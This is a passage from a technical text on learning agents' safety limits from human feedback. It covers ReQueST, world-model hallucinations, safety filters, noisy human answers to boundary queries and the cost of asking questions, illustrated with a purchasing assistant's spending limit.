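        ask the user to mark each step good, unsafe or neutral
    retrain the four networks on all the marks so far
deploy an agent that plans with the world model and the predicted marks
```

Asking whether a step is unsafe is a membership query, and marking steps as good or neutral teaches the learner its task. Each mark has a fixed value, such as 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, and the trained agent looks for the plan with the highest predicted total value.

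The four criteria produce quite different questions. The last column of the table describes the clips that they led to in a driving game.

| The learner looks for a trajectory that | What the answer can do | Clip in the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| the networks disagree about | settle boundary cases | the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| the networks rate highly | expose false permissions | the car follows the road and takes a turn |
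| the networks rate badly | add examples of danger, or expose over-restriction | the car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| differs most from those already marked | cover unfamiliar behaviour | the car stands still |

The first criterion is related to query by committee. It measures how far each network's predicted probabilities are from the average of all four. If two networks assign a probability of 1 to a step being unsafe and the other two assign a probability of 1 to it being neutral, the disagreement is one bit. The disagreement is zero when all four give even odds, even though each prediction is uncertain. If the user finds these clips easy to judge, the networks still need training, but if the user finds them ambiguous too, it may be time to stop.

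The weight λ controls how realistic the questions are. In the score J + λ log p, p is the probability that the world model assigns to the trajectory. Suppose one clip shows the robot stopping 10 centimetres from the top step, with J = 0.5 and log p = −2, and another shows it floating above the third step, with J = 0.9 and log p = −10. The learner asks about the floating robot if λ = 0, and about the robot that stopped if λ is above 0.05. Reddy and colleagues also tested an extreme setting they call λ = ∞, where the learner chooses only the actions and the world model calculates what follows.

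People find unnatural clips hard to judge, which is a reason to make λ large. But a large λ also keeps the questions close to the recordings, so they are unlikely to cover dangers that nobody has recorded.

### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with three random seeds for each. The "user" was always a program that knew the right answers.

In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. During training, it started in the lower left corner, near the goal and far from the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner, next to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines could get feedback only on trajectories they had followed in the training environment. One acted on its current predictions, and the other moved at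 random. Both recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The order of ReQueST's questions shows how it avoided this. The first demonstrations led up and to the right from the starting corner to the goal, so the networks predicted that going further in that direction would be even better. The criterion that favors highly rated trajectories therefore produced questions about the far corner, and the answers corrected the mistake. Later, the questions on which the networks disagreed clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap.

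This test favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the trap in a place rarely reached during training, and they described the task as a sanity check. When they tested the agents from the training start instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, or did worse. They also wrote the rules of movement by hand, set λ to 0 and made each question one step long. The agent could move at most 1% of the map's width per step, but a question could jump from the corner to any point, so the learner could in effect pick any place on the map and ask whether it was in the trap. The result shows the value of membership queries about unvisited places, but it is little evidence of whether a learned world model could depict those places.

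The second task, recognising handwritten digits, has a similar weakness. The baselines could ask only about the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better, but the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten digits.

Car racing was the hardest task for the world model, which had to predict images from above the track. ReQueST beat both baselines even though the training and test conditions were the same, mainly because the baselines rarely left the road and so learned little about leaving it. The most realistic setting, λ = ∞, worked best. Choosing clips by the four criteria gave a much higher score than sampling them at random from the same world model. Dropping the criterion for badly rated trajectories hurt performance the most, because the learner then got too few unsafe examples. But the score added 10 points for each new patch of road and took off only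 1 for leaving it, so it measured driving more than safety.

### Human explorers and human answers

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and the flat maps with a 3D arena seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

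Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions not to fall. The researchers trained the world model on the resulting 15,000 recordings. One contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 clips of random behaviour generated by the world model, and another two hours judging 200 clips that the learner had composed to get the highest or lowest predicted reward. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom as soon as the agent got too close to the edge.

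Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error. Even in its best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. In ReQueST's training, contractors caused all the falls by mistake while exploring, so more careful explorers could have brought the number close to zero. But the standard agent learned to eat all three apples, while ReQueST's agent averaged two and an agent that moved at random averaged one.

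In a second version, the distance between two red blocks in the arena determined the standard agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent, whose rewards came from the contractors' curves, was the only one that could do the task. It touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

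### Watching for the world model, asking for the limit

Of the 170 hours of human work, ten went to answering questions and the rest to exploring the arena. The learner used recordings of the exploration to learn how the arena looks and moves, including where the ground ends. The recordings didn't indicate that falling was bad, so it learned that from the answers.

Unlike inverse constraint learning, this method doesn't require the people in the recordings to be efficient or to have known goals. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to look at the walls, walk in different ways and sometimes leave the apples alone. This aimless behaviour improves the world model because it covers more of the arena.

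The limit was also easier to learn than the world model. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 judged clips, while the world model's predictions kept improving as the researchers added recordings. The world model can also be reused. If the owner of the arena later forbids the area around the gate, the learner needs new answers but no new exploration. Reddy and colleagues similarly point out that a designer can spread the harm from any accidents during the first stage over many later tasks.

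The recordings may not have to include accidents. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained one, trained a new world model, collected new judgments and found no significant change in the agent's safety. This was possible because the contractors had marked down any clip in which the agent was too close to the edge, so the learner could avoid falling without seeing a fall. Some dangers have no such warning signs, and Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the gripper opens.

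For dangers like that, the learner probably needs to have seen something go wrong. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, recommend adding past failures or harmless imitations of them, such as a robot dropping plastic cups. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot arms inside a video world model, asks people no questions and instead uses 750 simulated trajectories with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks. A network trained on those trajectories predicts contact with obstacles. On the main benchmark, the share of tasks the robot completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. This is a good substitute for human answers when a simulator can check the limit, as with "don't hit anything", but it wouldn't help with a limit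 that depends on what a particular household minds.

### Playing inside the world model

ReQueST needs a lot of computation to generate its questions. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran it with a human user on the car racing task, each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate. The best version needed 75 clips, so the user would have spent about four hours waiting and about 100 minutes answering.

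Their alternative, DROPJ, lets the user drive the car inside the world model. All the clips used in the questions came from ten drives of about 30 seconds each. In some of them the user deliberately drove onto the grass, which was harmless because the grass was simulated. To test this change alone, the researchers kept ReQueST's three marks and replaced only the source of the clips. The resulting agent scored somewhat higher over ten test drives (p = 0.06), and its time on the grass did not differ significantly.

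The user's own driving saved hours of computing without a detectable loss of safety. However, people will act out the dangers they think of, while ReQueST's criteria can expose a false permission that nobody suspected. Kazantzidis and colleagues mapped both sets of clips and found that the user's covered a much larger area overall but missed a few regions that ReQueST's reached. They suggest starting with human driving and adding a few rounds of composed questions where computing time allows.

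DROPJ also changes the questions. It shows the user two short clips and asks whether each is safe. It asks which is better only if the user says both are safe. The first two questions have the form of membership queries, although the learner draws the clips at random from the user's drives instead of choosing informative ones.

The answers train a network to predict a reward for every step. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that the user prefers the first is

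P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When both clips are safe and the user prefers the first, the training target for P is 0.75. An exact fit makes R₁ − R₂ equal to ln 3 (about 1.1). When the first is safe and the second isn't, the target is 1, which no finite difference can reach, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. When both are unsafe, the target is 0.5.

With 500 pairs of clips, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than when the user gave only preferences (p = 0.004, or p = 0.02 when the user could also call two clips equally good). It slowed down for turns, and its driving score fell. A second person independently answered the same questions, and the car trained on those answers never touched the grass in its test drives. By comparison, an agent that learned by trial and error in the real game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

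But DROPJ still puts the limit inside the reward, with the weaknesses that Lindner and Yue found in learned penalties. Driving on the grass is heavily penalised but not forbidden. The network can also learn to penalise the wrong feature. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both, most likely because the network had learned to stay on grey and avoid green. The user had correctly answered questions about leaving the road, but the clips had never shown the road in a different colour.

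Surprisingly, the world model didn't have to be very good. Kazantzidis and colleagues normally trained it on 600 recorded drives. With only 25, it could barely reproduce a turn, yet the car that had learned from the safety questions performed only slightly worse. With ten, the car could no longer plan. Staying on a road may be unusually easy with a poor world model, since a blurred road is still recognisable. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the world model generally needed more recordings.

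### When the world model gets the danger wrong

A world model can also produce a clear, convincing video of something impossible. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines a hallucination as fluent, visually plausible output that no longer matches reality, and notes that later stages of the prediction amplify early errors.

In a simple example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings of a car that had never entered a hazardous area, then used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in. In the predicted images, the car reached the area and then jumped to a safe place elsewhere.

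Users' answers can't correct a world model that wrongly predicts a safe outcome. If the clip ends with the car in a safe place, the user is right to label that ending "safe". Even if the networks that learn the limit were perfect, the agent might still drive into the hazard, because it plans with the same faulty predictions. If the world model shows 10% of dangerous plans as harmless, asking more questions about its clips won't reduce that share.

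Planning makes the problem worse, because an agent picks the plan that looks best. Rahtz and colleagues' agent compared 128 random plans at a time. Suppose 64 of them would take it over the edge, and the world model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly showing each of those as safe. The chance that at least one fatal plan looks safe is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The agent will choose that plan if it also seems to be the quickest way to an apple.

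Blurred clips can lead the learner to record a dangerous situation as harmless. In the 3D arena, apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to give a score of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. Looking at a blank wall also scored 0, while being too close to the edge scored −10, so a clip in which blur hid the edge got the same score as a harmless one. Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip unclear questions instead, and both of their labellers skipped the same 172 out of 600, partly because of hallucinations. Skipping avoids false labels, but the learner gets no information about those situations.

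Errors can also make a learner too strict. World models compress each image into a short list of numbers, and a safe situation and an unsafe one may get the same list. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter working from those numbers has to treat both situations alike, so it can't refuse the unsafe one without refusing the safe one too. More answers about either situation won't help until the two have different lists. In that work, the filter that refused the fewest safe actions used a separate encoder for safety.

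One precaution is to treat predictions as unsafe when they are too uncertain. Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next situation and used disagreement between them as a warning. Like ReQueST, their filter relied on a world model, but it was trained on labelled recordings, without asking people questions. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty in the world model and 20% with one that also avoided uncertain predictions. The robot left 8% of attempts unfinished with the second filter, compared with 1% with the first. A version trained only on successful attempts failed 28% of the time, so leaving out the accidents made the robot less safe here, unlike in the 3D arena.

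This precaution has a drawback for a learner that asks questions, because the world model is least sure about situations it has rarely seen, and those are often the ones the learner most needs to ask about. Discarding every uncertain clip would bring back the weakness of a large λ.

Disagreement between the networks can also fail as a warning. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) sent a simulated car across a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. The networks' predictions stayed similar but were all wrong, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter, which compares each prediction with the next camera image and becomes more cautious after a large error, steered the car away in time. They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin, while they fed the world model out-of-date camera images. The filter prevented twice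 as many failures as the best alternative.

This check needs real observations, so it can't vet a question about somewhere the robot has never been. *MEND* (2026) describes a detector that needs no labels and picks out the parts of a predicted image that look wrong, so that a program can correct them or save them for retraining. A designer could use something similar to screen clips before showing them to people. But a detector that examines only the predicted situation may miss an error like the car that jumped to safety, because the car ended up in an ordinary-looking place. Seo and colleagues compared two filters in a driving task where the recordings contained no failures. Averaged over safe and unsafe cases, accuracy was 77% for the filter that judged each predicted situation by itself and 92% for the one that also considered the action.

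## How reliable answers are near the boundary

In 1992, Lang and Baum reported on an attempt to teach a computer to recognise handwritten digits by letting it choose its own examples. The algorithm, which Baum had published a year earlier, typically made up images like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7 and asked people to classify them. Their answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) attribute the failure to questions that were too hard for people to answer reliably. They add that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

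A learner that keeps halving its version space will end up asking questions close to the boundary. In the spending example, the ninth and tenth questions were whether the assistant may spend $599.61 and $600.59. A user who has never put a number on the limit can easily answer for $100 or $950, but not for those amounts. A case the learner can't predict can still be easy for the user. An assistant that has only seen prices can't predict whether it may buy $300 of gift cards, while the user may know immediately. Unreliable answers are a concern when a question is difficult for both the learner and the user.

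### Answers that turn into coin flips

Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, worked out how much this costs a learner. Put the possible spending limits on a scale from 0 to 1, let θ be the true limit, and let η(x) be the probability that the user says an amount x is permitted. The user leans towards the right answer on both sides of the limit, and the lean grows with distance:

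|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ c × |x − θ|^(k−1) near the limit, for some constant c > 0.

If k = 1, the user's chance of being right stays above 50% by some fixed margin, however close the price is to the limit. If k = 2, that chance can fall linearly to 50% as the price approaches the limit. For larger k, the answers can be almost random over a wide range around the limit.

When k = 1, a learner can cope by never treating an answer as final. Suppose the user is right 80% of the time, and every limit from $0 to $1,000 is equally likely at first. The assistant asks about $500, and the user says yes. The assistant now assigns an 80% probability to the limit being above $500 and asks about the price that splits the total probability in half, which is $687.50 (it would be $750 if answers were always right). If the user says no, the halfway point drops to about $570. A wrong answer moves the next question away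 from the true limit, but later answers can outweigh it, whereas in ordinary halving one wrong answer rules out the true limit for good.

For a variant of this method, Castro and Nowak derive an average error of at most

2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 − 4μ²))^(n/2)

after n questions, if the user is right with probability at least 1/2 + μ. By this formula, coming within $1 on average takes about 70 questions if the user is right 90% of the time, and about 1,500 if the user is right 60% of the time. That is a lot more than ten, but the error still falls exponentially.

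When k is greater than 1, it no longer does. The best possible error then falls as

chosen cases: n^(−k/(2k−2))

random labelled cases: n^(−k/(2k−1)).

"Error" here means how much more often the learned rule disagrees with the person's answers than the true limit would.

A rough calculation for k = 2 shows where these rates come from. At a distance d from the limit, the right answer is more likely than the wrong one by an amount proportional to d, so detecting the difference takes about 1/d² answers. A learner that asks all n questions at about that distance can locate the limit to within about d = n^(−1/2). With random cases, only a share d fall that close, so the learner gets about n × d useful answers and can locate the limit to within about d = n^(−1/3). A rule that is off by d misjudges a share d of all cases, and in those cases the person's own answers favour one verdict by only about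 d. The error is therefore about d², which is 1/n for chosen cases and n^(−2/3) for random ones.

The table shows how many answers an error of 0.001 takes, ignoring constants.

| k | Chosen cases | Random labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 63,100 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 251,000 | 501,000 |

As k grows, both numbers approach a million and the advantage of choosing cases disappears. Both columns count only cases that come with a verdict, so the comparison doesn't apply to demonstrations such as receipts.

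For k = 2, an error of 0.001 means missing the limit by about √0.001 of the range, or $32 if the range is $1,000. If every answer were correct, five questions would be enough to reach the same accuracy.

In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak argue that k = 2 is the most likely case in practice, because small random errors in measuring a case smooth out any sudden jump in the answers. They also extend the rates to limits that depend on several quantities. If the limit is a curve of unknown shape relating two quantities, with no steep sections, reaching the same error takes about 31,600 chosen cases or a million random ones. No user will answer that many questions, so a learner facing this noise has to accept a less accurate rule or assume more about the limit's shape.

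The best place to ask is a short distance from the limit, but the learner doesn't know where the limit is. Castro and Nowak therefore ask only about prices on a grid, such as multiples of $30, and divide the questions among three grids, each shifted slightly from the others. At most one grid can have a price very close to the limit, so at least two will give usable results.

Under their measure of error, a mistake near the limit counts for almost nothing, because the person was nearly undecided about that case anyway. This is reasonable for spending, but less so for a robot at the top of a staircase. Someone watching a video may be unable to tell whether the robot's wheels are just short of the edge or just past it, and so have to guess, but the fall is just as bad. For limits like that, the distance between the estimated limit and the true one is a better measure. With k = 2, halving that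 distance takes four times as many answers if the cases are chosen, or eight times as many if they are random.

### Asking 65 times

The simplest defence against wrong answers is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 60% of the time, it takes about 65 independent answers for a 95% chance that the majority is right. It takes seven if each answer is right 80% of the time, and three at 90%.

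Suppose the user is right 90% of the time about prices $160 from the $600 limit, and accuracy falls in a straight line to 50% at the limit. The assistant then needs 65 answers at $560, where the user is right 60% of the time, and about 6,800 at $596, where the user is right 51% of the time.

All this assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if they come from the same person. Angluin and colleagues call an error persistent if the same question always gets the same answer. If the user pictures a bicycle they badly want every time they hear "$640", asking 65 times will produce 65 wrong answers. Even if one person's answers to the same question have a correlation of only 0.5, 65 of them carry about as much information as two independent ones. Repeating a question helps correct slips, such as tapping the wrong button, but not a misjudgement that the person makes every time.

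To catch a persistent error, the learner has to ask about related cases. If the limit is a single cut-off and the user says yes to $640 but no to $610, $625 and $650, the yes is probably the mistake. Angluin and colleagues describe algorithms that use groups of related questions in this way, as an error-correcting code uses extra digits to repair a damaged message.

The learner could also ask other people. This works well for limits such as the distance a robot should keep from a staircase, because many people can judge the same video and probably want the same thing. It doesn't work for a household's spending limit, which people outside the household don't know.

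### Letting people say "I don't know"

People who must answer yes or no to a question they can't judge will guess, and the learner can't tell a guess from a considered answer. An "I don't know" option avoids this. Angluin and colleagues compared wrong answers with "I don't know" answers for a learner that can also propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Any class of rules that such a learner can learn efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned efficiently when the respondent says "I don't know" in those cases instead. They also found a class for which the number of questions grows far faster with wrong answers than with "I don't know" answers.

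They let the final rule treat the "don't know" cases either way, since a person who can't classify a blur won't mind how the computer classifies it. With a safety limit, the assistant should treat these cases as forbidden until it has approval. They also describe an approach by Frazier and colleagues that learns a three-way division into permitted, forbidden and unknown. The respondent has to be consistent about what they don't know. For example, someone with a single cut-off who permits $500 can't be unsure about $400. An assistant that learned such a division could make purchases of up to $540 on its own, ask about each purchase from $540 to $660, and never suggest anything above that.

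Unclear cases matter more when they come up more often. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) assume that questions near the limit may get wrong or "don't care" answers, but that all real cases lie further away. Under this assumption, they show how to learn a limit that requires meeting both of two linear trade-offs. The assumption is plausible for a household that buys only groceries and the occasional appliance, but not if it also takes out a $600 subscription, which is close to the limit.

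"I don't know" answers can show the learner where the limit is, if people give them more often as cases get closer to it. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi use this pattern in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*. Their learner asks repeatedly about three points that divide the remaining range into quarters. If people are unsure significantly less often at the lowest point than at the middle one, the limit must be closer to the middle one, and the learner can discard the bottom quarter. It applies the same test to the top quarter, and also uses the yes and no answers when they clearly favour one side.

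Using people's uncertainty to locate the limit can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If, close to the limit, both the share of people who give a definite answer and the reliability of those answers shrink in proportion to the distance from it, locating the limit to within 1% of the range takes on the order of 100 questions, compared with a million for an earlier method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This reduction depends on uncertainty rising all the way to the limit. If 68% of people are unsure about everything in a broad band around the limit, their uncertainty doesn't show where in the band it is. The method also treats every reply as independent, which fits a crowd better than a single user.

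Sometimes a person is undecided because either answer is fine. The user might not care, for example, whether the assistant checks before spending between $550 and $650. The learner should then stop asking about that range, but it can't easily tell complete indifference from a slight preference. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022) proved in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* that this difficulty can cancel the benefit of choosing questions. If such ties are possible, the shape of the limit is unknown and cases are spread fairly evenly, choosing cases reduces error no faster than drawing them at random, apart from a constant factor. The paper leaves open whether the same is true for simpler kinds of limit, such as linear ones. In practice, an "I don't mind" option might let the user report indifference that the learner couldn't detect from hundreds of yes-or-no answers.

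### Careless answers

The theory doesn't specify how unreliable people are. Some wrong answers are careless. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people judge the safety of chatbot conversations. They discarded the work of 19 people (15%) because some had gone through the conversations suspiciously fast and others had given every conversation the same rating. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 13% of 1,410 participants failed at least one attention check.

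A researcher can leave such people out, but a purchasing assistant can't replace its only user. It can still include a question with an obvious answer, such as whether it may spend $5,000 without asking, and discard the other answers from that session if the user says yes.

### Changing answers

The attentive participants in Keswani and colleagues' study also contradicted themselves. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides, so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two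 weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly split. Keswani and colleagues also used each person's other answers to estimate how close each repeated pair was to that person's dividing line. Answers were less stable for pairs closer to the line, as Castro and Nowak's model assumes. People who took longer to answer were also somewhat less consistent, so a learner could treat a slow answer as a sign that the answer may be unreliable.

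Even at the unstable end, people gave their usual answer about 80% of the time, well above the 60% in the example above. But everyone saw the same six pairs, which the researchers had chosen to range from easy to difficult. A learner that selected the cases closest to one person's dividing line would probably get less consistent answers. The participants were also choosing between two patients, which is slightly different from saying whether something is permitted.

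If people changed their answers because they had thought harder, the learner should use the later ones. To test for this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), asked participants three times to judge the same dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Most of the changes look like noise, since those between the first and second rounds tended not to last until the third, and people who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were no more or less likely to change their answers.

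The kidney study's results are more mixed. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices can't show which. They suggest asking people for their reasons, or pointing out the inconsistency so people can resolve it. A purchasing assistant could easily do the second by saying, "Last week you said $620 was fine, but today you said $600 was too much. Which is right?"

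Whether choosing questions still helps depends on where the inconsistency comes from. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this with simulated people, using up to 50 comparisons each. They compared random questions with two selection methods. One picked the pair closest to its current estimate of the dividing line. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose answer would, by its estimate, reveal the most about the person's priorities.

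When mistakes were more common for close calls, the Bayesian learner still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise, but the learner that chose questions closest to the dividing line lost its advantage. When the simulated people instead weighed the features slightly differently each time, neither learner beat random questions in most settings. When people changed their priorities after 20 or 30 questions and there were ten features, both learners did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because the old answers had steered them towards the wrong cases. The researchers suggest giving recent answers more weight or discarding the first few. A learner would need to know what kind of inconsistency to expect to choose between these fixes.

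Real people may be less consistent than the simulated ones in ways that these models leave out. For example, their answers can depend on the order of the questions. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma, which asks whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. The number of lives at stake went up step by step and then down again. Most people were consistent, but 24.6% either changed their answer at some threshold or gave answers that depended on the direction. A user whose answers depend on the direction might accept every price up to $650 when the assistant starts low, but nothing above $550 when it starts high. The assistant could approach the limit from both directions and use the lower figure.

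Answers can also depend on the form of the question. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgments can reverse when the task changes, and supports the view that people sometimes construct these judgments on the spot. A cautious assistant might therefore ask both "May I spend $640 without asking?" and "Should I check with you before spending $640?", which are logically equivalent, before relying on the answer.

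People may also choose differently when a situation is real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this in 2018 by asking people whether to give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. Some participants faced real mice and didn't know the shock was fake. Those who only read a description were about twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone, and people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did in the real one, which is a problem for any learner that relies on hypothetical queries. However, the real decision isn't necessarily the better guide, because a user looking at a beautiful bicycle may approve a price they regret a week later. If a user's answers about imagined and real purchases at the same price differ, the assistant should keep asking about that case.

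### Disagreement between people

When several people answer, they may disagree because they want different limits. After removing careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 ratings for each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A safety expert also rated each conversation. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

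Chance errors would mostly cancel out across 104 raters, so the expert and the crowd must have been applying different standards. Adding more raters would only measure the crowd's standard more precisely. If the expert's standard is right, a system that follows the majority will wrongly permit almost a third of these conversations.

As with individual people, the disagreement is greatest away from the clear cases. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system were. A language model had written versions of the requests at eleven levels of harm, from 0 to 1, and people disagreed most about those between 0.4 and 0.8. Raters' characteristics explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of characteristics. For instance, people with more experience of abuse online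 tended to see more harm. These figures are small, but models that took account of the individual rater predicted the ratings significantly better, so at least some of the disagreement is systematic.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes 225 prompts that at least two people rated on a four-point scale. To find borderline cases, the researchers chose prompts that a strong safety filter had got wrong. After the researchers reduced the scale to two verdicts, the raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If the two verdicts were equally common, two raters would have agreed on about 78% of the prompts. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale, so a four-point answer may show the learner that a case is close even when the raters' verdicts conflict.

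Asking several people can reveal disagreement, but someone still has to decide how to handle it. Suppose 40% of people think a case should be forbidden, and the learner asks three people at random. If it follows the majority, it will permit the case 65% of the time. If it forbids anything that even one of them objects to, that falls to 22%. The stricter rule makes sense when one person's objection should be enough to forbid something, as with a robot in a shared house. For a personal assistant, it's better to learn a separate limit for each user.

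### Easier questions and a safety margin

A learner can avoid much of this trouble by asking about cases that people find easy. In the example where the user's reliability falls in a straight line, the assistant needs 65 independent answers about $560 but only three about $440. If the household rarely spends more than $440 on a purchase, it loses little when the assistant asks only the easier question.

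This is harder to reconcile with the efficient methods from learning theory. To certify a set of past months as safe using Hanneke and colleagues' method, the assistant draws a triangle around them and asks about its corners, which lie outside the household's experience and may be close to the limit. One wrong yes could lead the assistant to permit a whole area that includes forbidden months. Asking about corners closer to the past months would be safer, but the triangle might then leave some of them out.

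However carefully the learner chooses its questions, some uncertainty about the limit will remain, and it has to set a cut-off anyway. The two kinds of error determine how far below its best estimate the cut-off should be. Let a be the cost of a false permission and b the cost of an over-restriction, and suppose prices near the limit are spread evenly. Raising the cut-off by a dollar adds a false permission if the true limit is below it, and removes an over-restriction if the true limit is above it. The best cut-off is where these balance:

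P(true limit is below the cut-off) = b / (a + b).

If a false permission is 99 times as bad as an over-restriction, the assistant should accept a 1% chance that its cut-off is too high. Suppose its best estimate of the user's limit is $600, with a standard error of $30 and a bell-shaped distribution. The cut-off should then be about $530. If the user's answers are less consistent and the standard error is $60, the cut-off should be about $460. When the cut-off is lowered in this way, unreliable answers mostly lead to extra approval requests, and false permissions stay rare.

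The margin covers only errors the assistant has allowed for. A persistent error, such as the bicycle the user always pictures, makes the estimate too high, and a standard error calculated from the user's replies won't include it.

### Receipts can be wrong too

Unreliable people are also a problem for learning by watching. If the former assistant broke the limit on one purchase in 100, a set of 100 receipts has a 63% chance of including at least one violation. If it does, an assistant that uses the largest receipt as its cut-off will set the limit too high. The chance of a violation rises with more receipts, to 99.8% for the 599 that it took to come within $1 of the limit.

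The assistant could ignore the largest 2% of receipts, but only if it has a good idea of how often the shopper overspent. Randomly chosen cases labelled by the shopper are less sensitive to the shopper's mistakes. The same fallible person judges them, but most are far from the limit and easy to judge. If prices are spread evenly up to $1,000, only 8% are within $40 of a $600 limit.

People's actions may also differ from what they would approve of. Keswani and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people's values are generally stable but that they apply them inconsistently. A receipt for $640 might be a lapse, an emergency or a sign that the limit is higher than the assistant thought. The user might remember which it was, but the assistant can't find out from more receipts.

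## What questions cost the people who answer them

The comparison between asking and watching has so far mostly counted questions and observations. For a household, it also matters how much trouble each one is. Let q be the cost of answering a question and o the cost of supplying an observation. Asking is cheaper when

(number of questions × q) + losses while asking < (number of observations × o) + losses while watching.

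The losses come from false permissions and over-restrictions while the limit is still unknown.

### The break-even price

In the spending example, ten questions replace about 599 receipts. If the losses are the same either way, asking takes less effort as long as a question takes less than 59.9 times as much effort as a receipt. If somebody has to photograph every receipt, at five seconds each, asking saves time as long as each question takes less than about five minutes to answer.

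A question can take only seconds to answer. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) labelled 400 robot scenarios with the correct next step in about 1.5 hours, or 13.5 seconds each. Scenarios with several steps took 36 seconds each.

But a shop or bank usually records purchases anyway, so collecting the receipts may take no extra work, which leaves the losses as the only drawback of watching. Suppose the former shopper, who knows the limit, stays on to make any purchase above the assistant's current cut-off. A permitted purchase needs the shopper only if it is larger than all the earlier ones, which has a 1/k chance of happening on the kth purchase. Over 599 purchases, this adds up to about seven hand-overs. If each hand-over takes two minutes, ten questions would take the same total time at 84 seconds each. If a hand-over is no more trouble than a question, watching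 is slightly less trouble overall, with about seven interruptions instead of ten.

The assistant doesn't have to ask all ten questions. If the limit could be anywhere in a range of R dollars, asking about the middle raises the safe cut-off by R/4 on average. With prices spread evenly up to $1,000, the user then avoids a needless approval on a fraction R/4,000 of purchases. If approving a purchase takes as much effort as answering a question, another question is worthwhile only while R is above 4,000 divided by the number of future purchases. An assistant that expects to make 1,000 purchases should stop after eight questions, and one that expects to make 50 should stop after four.

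### Mistakes that can't be undone

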